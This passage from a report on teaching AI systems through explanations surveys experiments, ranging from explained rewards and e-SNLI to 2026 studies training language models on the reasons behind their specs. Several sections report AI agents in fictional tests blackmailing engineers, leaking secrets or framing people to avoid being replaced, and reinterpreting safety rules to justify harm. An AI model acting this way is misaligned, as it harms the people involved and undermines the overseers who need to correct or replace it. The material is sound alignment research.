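A program wrote two kinds of sentence. When the learner came close to an object, the sentence described it, for example "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After a choice, it gave the reason for the result, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The learner never received these sentences as input. It had to produce them, and training penalised it for wrong words:

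$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{explanation}}$$

The choice of action and the sentence both depended on the same network. To write "uniquely horizontal-striped", the network had to represent stripes and compare them across objects, and the part that chose actions could then use that comparison. Nobody had to supply sentences during the test.

| Task | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
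| Odd one out, two-dimensional room | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, three-dimensional room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Learning to experiment, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Learning to experiment, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Choosing at random among the four objects gives 25% accuracy. In the flat room, the learner without explanations solved the task when the odd object differed in position and partly learned to identify it by colour, but made little progress with shape and texture. When the task used only position and colour, the learner learned just as fast without explanations as with them. So the explanations helped only where the features were harder to learn.

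In the two experimenting tasks, a hidden rule, such as "only shape counts", changed from one episode to the next. In each of the first three trials, the learner could change one object's colour, shape or texture and see whether choosing the resulting odd one out earned a reward. The fourth trial offered a reward ten times as large. During training, the explanation given after each choice also named the feature that counted. The learner had to predict this explanation and was never shown it, so it couldn't read the answer from it.

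Another test measured which cue the learner had picked up. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so any one of these features was enough to identify it. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature. Some learners had trained with explanations that mentioned only one of the features, while the rewards stayed the same.

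| Explanations in training | Chose by colour | Chose by shape | Chose by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 24.2% | 15.4% |
| Only about colour | 95.5% | | |
| Only about shape | | 87.5% | |
| Only about texture | | | 86.2% |

This is the bird problem with a real neural network, and the explanation usually determined which feature the network learned to use. It is the strongest result in this part of the field because the rewards did not favor one feature over another.

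Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether any extra text would have been enough. Randomly chosen sentences unrelated to the room didn't help. Sentences that fitted the room but ignored what the learner had just done led to slower learning on the basic task and no learning on the experimenting tasks. Giving the learner the explanations as input didn't help either, and it interfered with learning to predict them, probably because the learner could copy the text.

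Lampinen and colleagues count a description such as "this is a red triangle" as an explanation, even though it doesn't give a reason. In the flat room, either descriptions or reasons alone were enough to learn the task, and in the three-dimensional room descriptions worked better. Reasons were essential only on the hard experimenting task. So part of the benefit in the simpler tasks came from naming the relevant features.

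Each condition had only two to five training runs, though most of the differences are too large to be due to chance. A bigger limitation for tutors is that a program wrote every sentence. The learner started with no language and needed a great many repetitions of similar sentences, which no person would want to write.

### Reasons attached to text

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations to about 570,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If an adult is holding a stick, for example, the adult can't be empty-handed. More than 6,000 paid workers wrote the explanations, one sentence for each pair's label.

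The original data had many accidental cues. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appeared mostly in contradictions, so a model that saw only the second sentence could get 67% of the labels right. Explanations were much harder to guess this way. On 100 examples, such a model got 66 labels right but only about 7 explanations. Learning to explain therefore seemed likely to push a model towards real understanding.

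Learning to write explanations as well as labels did not make a network's labels more accurate. It scored 83.96% on labels, and a network that learned only labels scored 84.01%. The test set contained the same accidental cues as the training set, so it could have hidden an improvement, but the gains on two other data sets were only 0.2 and 0.3 points. When the network's label was right, its explanation was right only about 35% of the time. The network had learned to write sentences that looked like explanations largely separately from learning to choose labels.

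*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) investigated why such efforts fail, using an artificial task in which each example is a row of 20 numbers. The first number is a code and the second is a 1 or a 2. Together they determine which two numbers to count, and the label depends on which of the two appears more often. For code 962, a 1 means comparing how often 80 and 40 appear, and a 2 means comparing how often 17 and 27 appear. The explanation lists the code and all four numbers.

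The model looked up explanations from earlier examples and read them along with each new one. With 5,000 explained examples, it got over 98% right. Without explanations it got about 62%, and ten times as many examples raised that only to 87%. Hase and Bansal concluded that this method works only under six conditions:

- The explanation supplies something that the model can't easily work out from the example.
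- Some visible feature, such as the code, connects a new example to the right explanation.
- Explanations of old examples are relevant to new ones.
- The model can learn what the explanations mean.
- The part that chooses labels works fairly well before the part that looks up explanations starts training.
- The look-up part also works fairly well before the other part starts training.

The fourth condition matters most for accidental cues. When the two pairs of numbers always agreed in training, explanations didn't help the model choose the right pair. Even when the pairs sometimes disagreed, explanations failed if they gave only the two numbers to count. A person would take those numbers to mean "count these", but to the model they were two more numbers at the end of a row. Ross and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem because its formula fixes the meaning of a mark before training begins.

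On three real data sets, including e-SNLI, Hase and Bansal found no significant gain from explanations at any size of training set. With all of e-SNLI, accuracy was 91.1% without explanations and 91.4% with them. On a data set about relationships between people and organisations, doubling the examples without explanations from 5,000 to 10,000 added 1.3 points, so a tutor would have done better to label more examples than to explain them.

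These models had far less knowledge of language than current ones, and Hase and Bansal expected later models to be better at interpreting explanations. That has happened for explanations placed in a prompt, at least in larger models. The evidence on training remains mixed:

| Work | What the model learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* | Labels and written reasons, with models of six sizes | Sometimes less reliance on accidental cues with little data, but often more with plenty of data |
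| *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) | Human explanations | Clear gains when the model's weights stayed fixed, small and unstable gains when all of them could change |
| Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning* | Ratings of conversations, with or without explanations | Better predictions with explanations in all 18 comparisons |

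Explanations seem to have clearly helped in a 2025 study by Shah and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Other language models supplied both the ratings and the explanations. The model's performance stayed stable when it was trained with explanations, but without them it often began to overfit after one pass through the data, meaning that it got worse on new conversations.

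But some random word sequences helped too, as long as they shared much of the explanations' vocabulary. Statements of confidence in a rating worked about as well as reasons for it. So at least part of the gain came from having to produce more text, which makes it harder for a model to fit the labels too closely. Similarly, in the 2023 work on models with fixed weights, deliberately corrupted explanations could work as well as human ones after a search for the best replacement words.

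A fair test therefore needs to compare the learner with two copies, one trained without explanations and one trained on scrambled or mismatched explanations of the same length. "Tell me why!" passed that test. Song and colleagues' training on revised answers partly passed it, since comments worked better than verdicts alone.

### Vapnik's theory of the teacher

Vladimir Vapnik, who helped invent the support vector machine, proposed a theory of why a teacher's remarks might speed up learning. According to *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (2013), he first called it "master-class" learning and later "learning using privileged information". Each training example consists of the input $x$, the label $y$ and the teacher's extra information $x^*$. After training, the learner receives only $x$.

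A support vector machine looks for a boundary that separates two classes with some room to spare. Real data usually contains awkward cases, so the machine allows each example $i$ to miss the target by an amount $\xi_i$, called its slack:

$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i$$

The learner needs only $w$ and $b$, which define the boundary, but it also has to estimate a slack for every example, so 10,000 photographs add 10,000 unknowns. According to *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014), if an oracle revealed the slacks, the learner would no longer have to work out which examples to treat as exceptions, and it could learn as fast as if the classes separated perfectly.

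In Vapnik's method, SVM+, the teacher stands in for the oracle. The learner assumes that it can calculate each slack from the teacher's information:

$$\xi_i = w^* \cdot x^*_i + b^*$$

Suppose a teacher rates every bird photograph for blur, how much of the bird is hidden, and how unusual its pose is. The learner then has to estimate three weights and a constant instead of a separate slack for each of 10,000 photographs. If a seabird is almost entirely behind a rock, the learner doesn't distort the boundary to fit that photograph.

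The possible gain is very large. With $n$ examples, the learner's excess error normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but in the fast case it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that the fast rate might need only 1,000 examples to reach an accuracy that takes a million at the slow rate.

The theory assumes, however, that the teacher's information predicts which examples are hard. The information must also be simple, since *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023) notes that Vapnik and a colleague derived the faster rate for information with few dimensions. A free-form sentence would first have to be reduced to a few numbers. The rates describe how the error shrinks as data grows, so they don't guarantee a thousandfold saving on any particular task.

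The theory also doesn't solve the problem of accidental cues. In the bird example, the background rule fits all four photographs perfectly, so every slack is already zero and the teacher has nothing to add. Vapnik's teacher tells the learner which examples to discount, which doesn't help when a wrong rule fits all of them. Ross and colleagues' tutor can help in that case because it tells the learner which features to discount.

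The same theory covers some cases in which the teacher is a machine. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015), which Vapnik co-wrote, treats distillation, where another model supplies the extra information, as a closely related case.

### Wrong reasons and misplaced marks

A network that can learn from explanations can usually learn the wrong thing from a bad one. In "Tell me why!", the learner chose by colour, shape or texture depending on which one the explanations mentioned. If the tutor had meant shape but talked about colour, the learner would have chosen by colour about 95% of the time, and its training rewards would have looked perfect.

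Mistakes are common in large collections of explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 1,000 of their workers' explanations and found an error rate of about 10%, rising to almost 20% for pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first. Many of these explanations were incomplete, partly because workers had an incentive to keep them short.

The method can also be too crude to convey what the tutor means. Suppose a doctor notices that the pneumonia model treats asthma as protective. The doctor wants to teach it that asthma raises the risk, but can only mark asthma as irrelevant. The model then stops treating asthma as protective, but can't learn that it is dangerous. Ross and colleagues suggest extending their method so that the tutor can specify whether a feature should count for or against an answer.

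Even a correct mark may not match what the network computes. The penalty measures only the effect of very small changes. When a network is almost certain of its answer, slightly darkening a grey square may make no difference, while changing the square from black to white could still reverse the answer. Marking individual pixels is also awkward because the background is in a different place in every photograph. And the network can get the same information from pixels that aren't marked. If water casts a bluish light on a bird's feathers, for example, marking the background doesn't remove that clue. Hong and colleagues found that features people regard as legitimate can still contain information about a shortcut, and that a model can keep using it.

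Ordinary test scores won't show any of this if the test data contains the same cue. Ross and colleagues therefore advise against using those scores to choose the strength of the penalty. They instead set it so that the first two terms in their formula are about the same size. The tutor also needs some test examples in which the cue suggests the wrong answer. For the bird learner, these could be fifty photographs of seabirds on land and fifty of landbirds over water, all kept out of training.

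## Teaching a language model the reasons for its rules

Developers can't show a language model an example of every situation it will meet, so they write a document describing how they want it to behave and use it in training. OpenAI calls this document a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls it a constitution. Developers have to decide how much to rely on rules and how much to explain the reasons for them. Two studies from May 2026 found that teaching a model the reasons made it behave much better in situations unlike its training examples. A critique from September 2026 confirmed part of this but found that a few contrary examples can undo much of the benefit.

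### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Examples of good conduct don't show why the conduct is good, so a model can learn the wrong lesson from them, just as an image classifier can learn an accidental cue. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with chat transcripts in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model trained on these could learn to prefer affordable things, American things, or just certain cheeses.

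Li and colleagues wrote two specs. One explained the cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other by a liking for American culture. They then trained two copies of a base model, Llama 3.1-8B, in two stages:

1. Each copy trained on generated documents that discussed one of the specs. This is the midtraining stage.
2. Both copies then trained on exactly the same cheese transcripts.

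The first copy then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that were trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts showed these values less strongly.

An ideal learner that was choosing between two motives, affordability ($A$) and American culture ($U$), would update its odds like this:

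$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{examples})}{P(U \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(U)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(x_i \mid A)}{P(x_i \mid U)}$$

Suppose the documents have made $A$ nine times as likely as $U$. A transcript showing a preference for cream cheese over Brie is equally likely under both motives, so even a thousand such transcripts leave the odds at 9 to 1. If a transcript showing a preference for an expensive American cheese over a cheap French one is nine times as likely under $U$, adding one brings the odds to 1 to 1, and adding a second brings them to 1 to 9. Language models don't carry out this calculation, but it shows that the documents should matter when the examples fit several motives equally well.

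The cheese result has proved hard to repeat. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried it on six models. They wanted to know whether the cheese transcripts have more effect after the documents than without them, so they calculated

$$\Delta = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{transcripts only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

where $T$ is how strongly a model expresses the value. If the four scores are 55%, 45%, 50% and 40%, $\Delta$ is 0, and the documents and transcripts have simply added up. Of the 12 combinations of model and value, six gave a clearly positive $\Delta$, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. With Llama, the family used in the original experiment, $\Delta$ was 16 points for American culture but −4 for affordability, which was within the margin of error. Baines and colleagues ran each condition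 only once and had to reconstruct some of the original materials. Still, a tutor shouldn't assume that a given model will connect the examples with the reasons.

### An agent that is about to be replaced

In the main test in Li and colleagues' study, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can then prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The misalignment rate is the share of test runs in which the model takes a harmful action, averaged over the scenarios.

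For this test, the spec discussed self-preservation at length. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why "the end justifies the means" is a poor guide for a model with little information about its situation, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short exchanges of one question and one answer, with no email or tools, so a model could do well on the test only by applying what it had learned to a very different setting.

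The comparison was with deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. In that method, a model first answers questions with the relevant safety rules in its prompt, so that its written reasoning refers to them. Fine-tuning then teaches it to produce the same reasoning and answers without the rules in the prompt. Reinforcement learning follows, with scores from a judge model that is given the rules. Li and colleagues imitated only the fine-tuning stage, so the comparison doesn't test OpenAI's full method.

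The table shows the misalignment rates, along with the rates that Baines and colleagues measured when they tested the released models again.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Repeat test | Qwen3-32B | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then those examples | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

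Baines and colleagues got similar rates when they trained the models themselves, but how much the documents help depends heavily on the model. In the repeat test, the documents cut the rate by 45 points on Qwen2.5 compared with examples alone, but by only 3 points on Qwen3, which learned most of what it needed from the examples and their reasoning.

The documents may still be useful where written reasoning isn't available or isn't wanted. Some researchers prefer not to train a model's reasoning directly, because they want to be able to read it for signs of trouble. On both models, documents followed by plain examples worked better than examples with reasoning.

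Li and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same rate. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many plain examples, or a tenth as many examples with reasoning. These ratios don't count the documents. They are a fair guide if people write the examples and a program generates the documents, but much less so if a program generates both.

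The advantage can vanish with enough examples. On Qwen3, training on examples with reasoning eventually brought the rate close to zero without any documents. Li and colleagues accept that their method may add little to large-scale reasoning training, but point out that a test can't distinguish between two methods once both score almost perfectly. Finding out whether a difference remains would take a harder test.

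### Bare rules, reasons and longer lists

Li and colleagues then asked what a spec should contain. They wrote three versions around the same five rules:

- The first stated each rule and what it required, without further explanation.
- The second added the values and motives behind each rule.
- The third split each rule into many more detailed ones, until the spec was as long as the second.

For each version of the spec, the two Qwen models were trained on the same amount of data generated from it. Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules, so extra detail helps even when it contains no reasons.

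Reasons did have an advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, a failure where the model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. For example, a model with a rule to protect the company's customers might argue that its replacement would serve them worse, so it must stop the replacement by any means.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
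| Rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This makes sense because each detailed rule blocks one misreading, while a reason counts against any reading that defeats the rule's purpose. The two longer specs were the same length, so the amount of text can't explain the difference between them. But the result rests on five rules, two models from one family and one type of scenario. It also depends on classifying the models' written reasoning, which may not be what drove their actions.

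### Anthropic's advice data

The second study from May, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), grew out of a problem with Anthropic's commercial Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mostly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chat and included no tasks in which the model acts through tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

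The researchers measured misconduct with three test scenarios, each of which gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmail, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on similar traps. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%, even though every one showed the right action in a situation very like the test.

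Next, the researchers changed how the assistant arrived at its answers by adding instructions to the prompt while generating the transcripts. These told it, for example, to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to admit uncertainty, and to argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. The researchers removed the instructions before training. The answers discussed the ethics of the situation at more length, and the rate after training fell to about 3%. This discussion was part of the answer itself because the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking mode.

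With about 85 million tokens of such data, the rate fell to about 1%. But a low rate after training on near-copies of the test is weak evidence that a model has improved in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such traps, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a data set in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why people who know the grid and answer for it should decide, and suggests letting software act alone only when the action is easy to reverse. The researchers produced the data in six steps:

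1. Split the constitution into sections.
2. Have Claude invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with instructions in the prompt to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

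Training on 3 million tokens of this advice produced the same improvement as training on the 85 million tokens of traps. Without step 4, the rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

The advice data was closer to the test than it looks. The researchers began by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them (a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests) and asking for relevant principles. But the model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit, which is better evidence of a general improvement than the results from the three traps.

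### Better reasons or better answers

In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, each step that added reasons also changed other things, so the results don't fully support their conclusion that reasons matter more than actions.

The drop from 15% to 3% doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the plain answers could include reasons too. In one published plain transcript, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The added instructions produced longer and more careful reasoning, but they also called for honesty, openness and respect for human decisions, so the model may have learned those attitudes rather than the arguments.

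The rewriting step is even harder to interpret. A rewrite can improve an answer's advice, tone and thoroughness as well as the reasons it gives. The drop from 19% to about 1% therefore shows that the rewriting was essential, but not which of these improvements mattered. Kutasov and colleagues also list the quality of answers as an important factor in its own right.

A stronger teacher can't explain these results, as it might in Song and colleagues' study of written comments, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the data that it then trained on. The rewriting model differed from the learner in having the text of the constitution in its prompt.

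To separate reasons from quality, someone could train copies of one model on four versions of the advice data, all containing the same number of tokens:

| Version | What the answers contain |
|---|---|
| Full | The rewritten advice with its reasons |
| No reasons | The rewritten advice, with practical detail in place of the reasons |
| Wrong reasons | The rewritten advice, with reasons taken from other conversations |
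| Reasons only | The original advice, with the rewritten reasons added |

If the version without reasons did as well as the full one, better answers would explain the improvement. If it did badly and the fourth version did well, the reasons would explain it. The third version would test whether a reason has to fit the case or whether any moral language works. Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a comparison. The third version is especially worth running because scrambled explanations sometimes helped about as much as real ones in previous work.

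Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with stories leave the same question open. They trained models on fiction in which an AI behaves well and a narrator describes how it reaches its decisions. Training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. But the researchers acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked, with or without the narrated reasons.

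The best evidence so far that reasons themselves help comes from Li and colleagues. In their cheese experiment, only the documents differed, and their comparison of specs tested reasons against rules of the same total length. Both experiments are small, and attempts to replicate the first have had mixed results.

### What people wrote and what models generated

In both studies, human tutors wrote or edited a document of principles, and language models turned it into training data. The tutors themselves wrote very little of what the models trained on.

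*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Askell with most of the text and other colleagues with large parts of the rest. It also says that several Claude models commented on drafts and often supplied first drafts of passages, so the document itself may be partly generated.

Kutasov and colleagues generated over 300 million tokens of text from a constitution, including some of the stories. Claude proposed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and subtypes of each, then wrote the documents. A fresh copy of Claude edited each one, and a final step scored them for consistency with the constitution. People wrote the prompts, which include practical advice such as a list of overused surnames to avoid. Models learned the content of the constitution better from these documents than from the same information rewritten as chats.

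This lets a human tutor teach much more in the same amount of time, but it also spreads mistakes. If Claude misreads a passage of the constitution, it can repeat the misreading when it writes, edits and scores the documents. As with other AI tutors, people should check a sample of the documents, starting with those based on the passages that are easiest to misunderstand.

### A model can recite a charter and ignore it

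A model may learn to quote its principles without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this and found that models with better recall of the constitution also followed it more closely when answering open questions, and blackmailed less often. But the match was incomplete. The models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did.

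Baines and colleagues found a much wider gap between models' words and their actions. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading voyages to crews. Under one motive, the Charter, the voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties. Under the other, Coin, it goes to the cheapest crew. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of text about one motive or the other. They then trained every copy on 8,192 assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice.

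When the two motives later led to different choices, the Charter copy followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the Coin copy picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had determined each copy's motive, which the examples left open. Baines and colleagues then repeated the training after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The Charter copy followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the Coin copy picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

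Conversation would not have revealed the change. The two Charter copies described the rules about equally well and were about equally likely to claim that they put rules before profit. Asking a model about its principles is therefore a poor test of whether it has adopted them. The tutor has to test it in situations where following a principle means giving something up.

Although only 2% of the examples caused the reversal, it is less strange than it sounds. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so by the odds formula they provided no evidence about which one was right. The 164 that did provide evidence all favored the same motive, so even an ideal learner would have switched. The result is still bad news for developers, because real training data contains mistakes, and a few consistent ones could outweigh a very large number of documents.

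The Charter documents also gave few reasons for the rules. The models that wrote them were prompted to show that the clerk applies each rule because the clerk's purpose is to apply the Charter exactly. A reader would learn what the Charter requires but not why it is a good charter. The experiment is therefore a stronger test of documents that describe rules than of documents that explain the reasons for them.

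The agent test, whose spec did contain real reasons, gave a less extreme result. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the examples, or about 200, the misalignment rate of Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents it was 65%. With 20% of the examples reversed, the documents no longer kept the rate below that of the original model. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% were reversed. Reasons seem to offer some protection against bad examples, but not much when there are many of them.

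### Rules without examples, and later training

Developers most need explanations to work for rules that they can't demonstrate. In another experiment with the trading crews, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of only five of the Charter's seven rules, though the documents described all seven. For the two rules without examples, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% on a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases with general descriptions of the two rules, so it seems wise to include worked cases for any rule that the fine-tuning examples won't cover.

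What the model learns also has to last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on a small Claude model. Copies trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning, and their conduct continued to improve. But the reinforcement learning tasks were designed to make the model harmless, so they encouraged the same kind of conduct.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a harder test. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, an older reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar questions.

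The copies differed as expected on questions close to the documents. On most tests of chat behaviour, the first two copies scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents, despite their opposite messages, may have worked by making the topic of good and bad AI conduct more prominent to the model.

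This is evidence against the idea that any uplifting text about AI will work. It is weaker evidence against teaching a model the reasons for its own rules, because the documents described fictional AIs, not the principles the model was meant to follow. The researchers also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. In the study by Li and colleagues, documents without matching examples also fell far short of the full effect.

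The kind of later training may matter too. When Baines and colleagues taught the crew assignments with supervised examples, the Charter documents gave one model a 34-point advantage over a copy without them. When they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the advantage was only 8 points. Versions that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

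All of these studies use a small number of artificial situations. Anthropic's researchers say their tests can't rule out harmful conduct in other situations, and OpenAI's say that training on text about AI safety may make a model better at recognising tests. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and expect that the leading companies have better training methods. A tutor can reduce these problems by excluding some kinds of situation from both the training data and the prompts used to generate it.

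### Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

An earlier constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*. In the January 2026 version, Askell and colleagues generally favour good values and judgement over strict rules, and try to explain the rules they keep.

Askell and colleagues' best argument is that teaching a rule can have side effects. Suppose Claude learns always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person. The training might also teach it that it is the kind of system that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and this could affect its conduct everywhere. If a model understands what a rule is for, it can recognise the cases the rule wasn't made for. Askell and colleagues also expect values that a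 model has examined and accepted to hold up better under pressure than imposed ones.

Some developers who teach a language model the reasons for its rules also accept that rules are easier to predict and check, and make it harder to talk a model into bad behaviour. They keep a few absolute limits for cases where mistakes would be catastrophic.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the case for explicit rules. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. A few hard rules bind everyone, so a user can't get help making a bomb. Developers and users can change the defaults, so a user can have the model insult them for fun. OpenAI wants its models to follow this ranking rather than decide for themselves what would benefit humanity.

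OpenAI argues that even a very clever model needs more guidance than "be helpful and safe", because intelligence doesn't settle disagreements about values. If that phrase were the only rule, the model would make all the difficult choices, and people would have nothing specific to dispute or revise. Written rules let outsiders tell whether a strange answer is a fault or a policy. They also make testing easier, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) published tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec.

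OpenAI also acknowledges the problem shown by the cheese experiment, that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation. The company says deliberative alignment helps but isn't a complete solution.

*Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), written in a personal capacity by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, calls the constitution remarkable but very different in flavour from the Model Spec. One argument in the discussion of that post is that models need laws just as people do, especially as models become smarter. A reader replied that Anthropic also spends dozens of pages telling Claude which rules and values to follow, and that the real disagreement is therefore about uncertain cases.

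Askell and colleagues wrote mainly for Claude, while OpenAI writes mainly for people. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises Anthropic for this, arguing that the constitution plays down its effects on the people who will live with the model. But a document can serve both audiences. OpenAI had already promised in its *Model Spec* (2025) to be open about important rules and the reasons for them.

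The two approaches have since moved closer together. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version adds guidance on using judgement in unfamiliar situations and drops most of the detailed rules about style, but it still puts human direction and oversight first.

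No experiment has compared the two full documents on the same model. The closest is a three-way test by Li and colleagues, in which reasons and detailed rules both helped. Rewarding good conduct can also get it to spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in fields outside the training.

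A model that follows a rule because of a reason may drop the rule when somebody persuades it that the reason doesn't apply, and neither company can avoid this risk when it explains its rules. Askell and colleagues therefore ask Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning. They admit some discomfort with this, since Claude might one day have good grounds to disagree. A tutor who explains a rule that allows no exceptions should also test whether the model still follows it when given a convincing argument for one.

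## Choosing which systems to tutor

Explanation works only on a learner that already has some knowledge. A language model can use the reason behind a rule because it already understands most of the words in that reason, but a learner that starts from nothing can't. This complicates the 2014 claim by Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett that tutoring brings large benefits to certain kinds of systems. They expected the greatest benefits for systems that begin with little knowledge, but one of their nine methods is explanation.

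### What a learner needs to use an explanation

Bieger and colleagues set a much longer list of requirements for explanation than for coaching. Today's language models meet most of it.

| Requirement | How far language models meet it |
|---|---|
| Enough language to follow a sentence about a future situation | Almost completely |
| Memory, and a way to find the right item in it later | Within one conversation, but beyond that only with further training or a separate store of notes |
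| Earlier knowledge to connect the new knowledge to | On most subjects |
| Ability to recognise the situation the words describe | Mostly in text, less reliably in images and on robots |
| Ability to carry out the action | In text and software, but on robots mainly where the movements are already familiar |

Memory is the weakest of these. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, written when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, names continual learning and visual processing as the two hardest remaining gaps. Training can partly fill the memory gap. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights learned about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. As in SDPO, it trained to match the predictions it would make with the help in its prompt. Its score on questions about the disasters rose from 0% to 89%, counting only answers with every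 detail right, and it scored 98% on questions that depended on the facts indirectly. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers reached 80% on both. Self-distillation also let a model learn three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones.

The last two rows are easy to overlook, because a learner can understand an explanation and still not act on it. In the *Feedback Friction* tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had received clear and correct feedback on most of the errors it kept making.

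In *The Pedagogical Pentagon*, Bieger and colleagues conclude that the tutor has to fit the method to the learner. It is pointless to use an analogy with a learner that can't reason by analogy, or to praise one that can't learn from reward. Their example is a chess teacher who explains everything aloud before realising that the pupil is deaf, which a short test beforehand would have revealed.

### AERA, NARS and OpenCog

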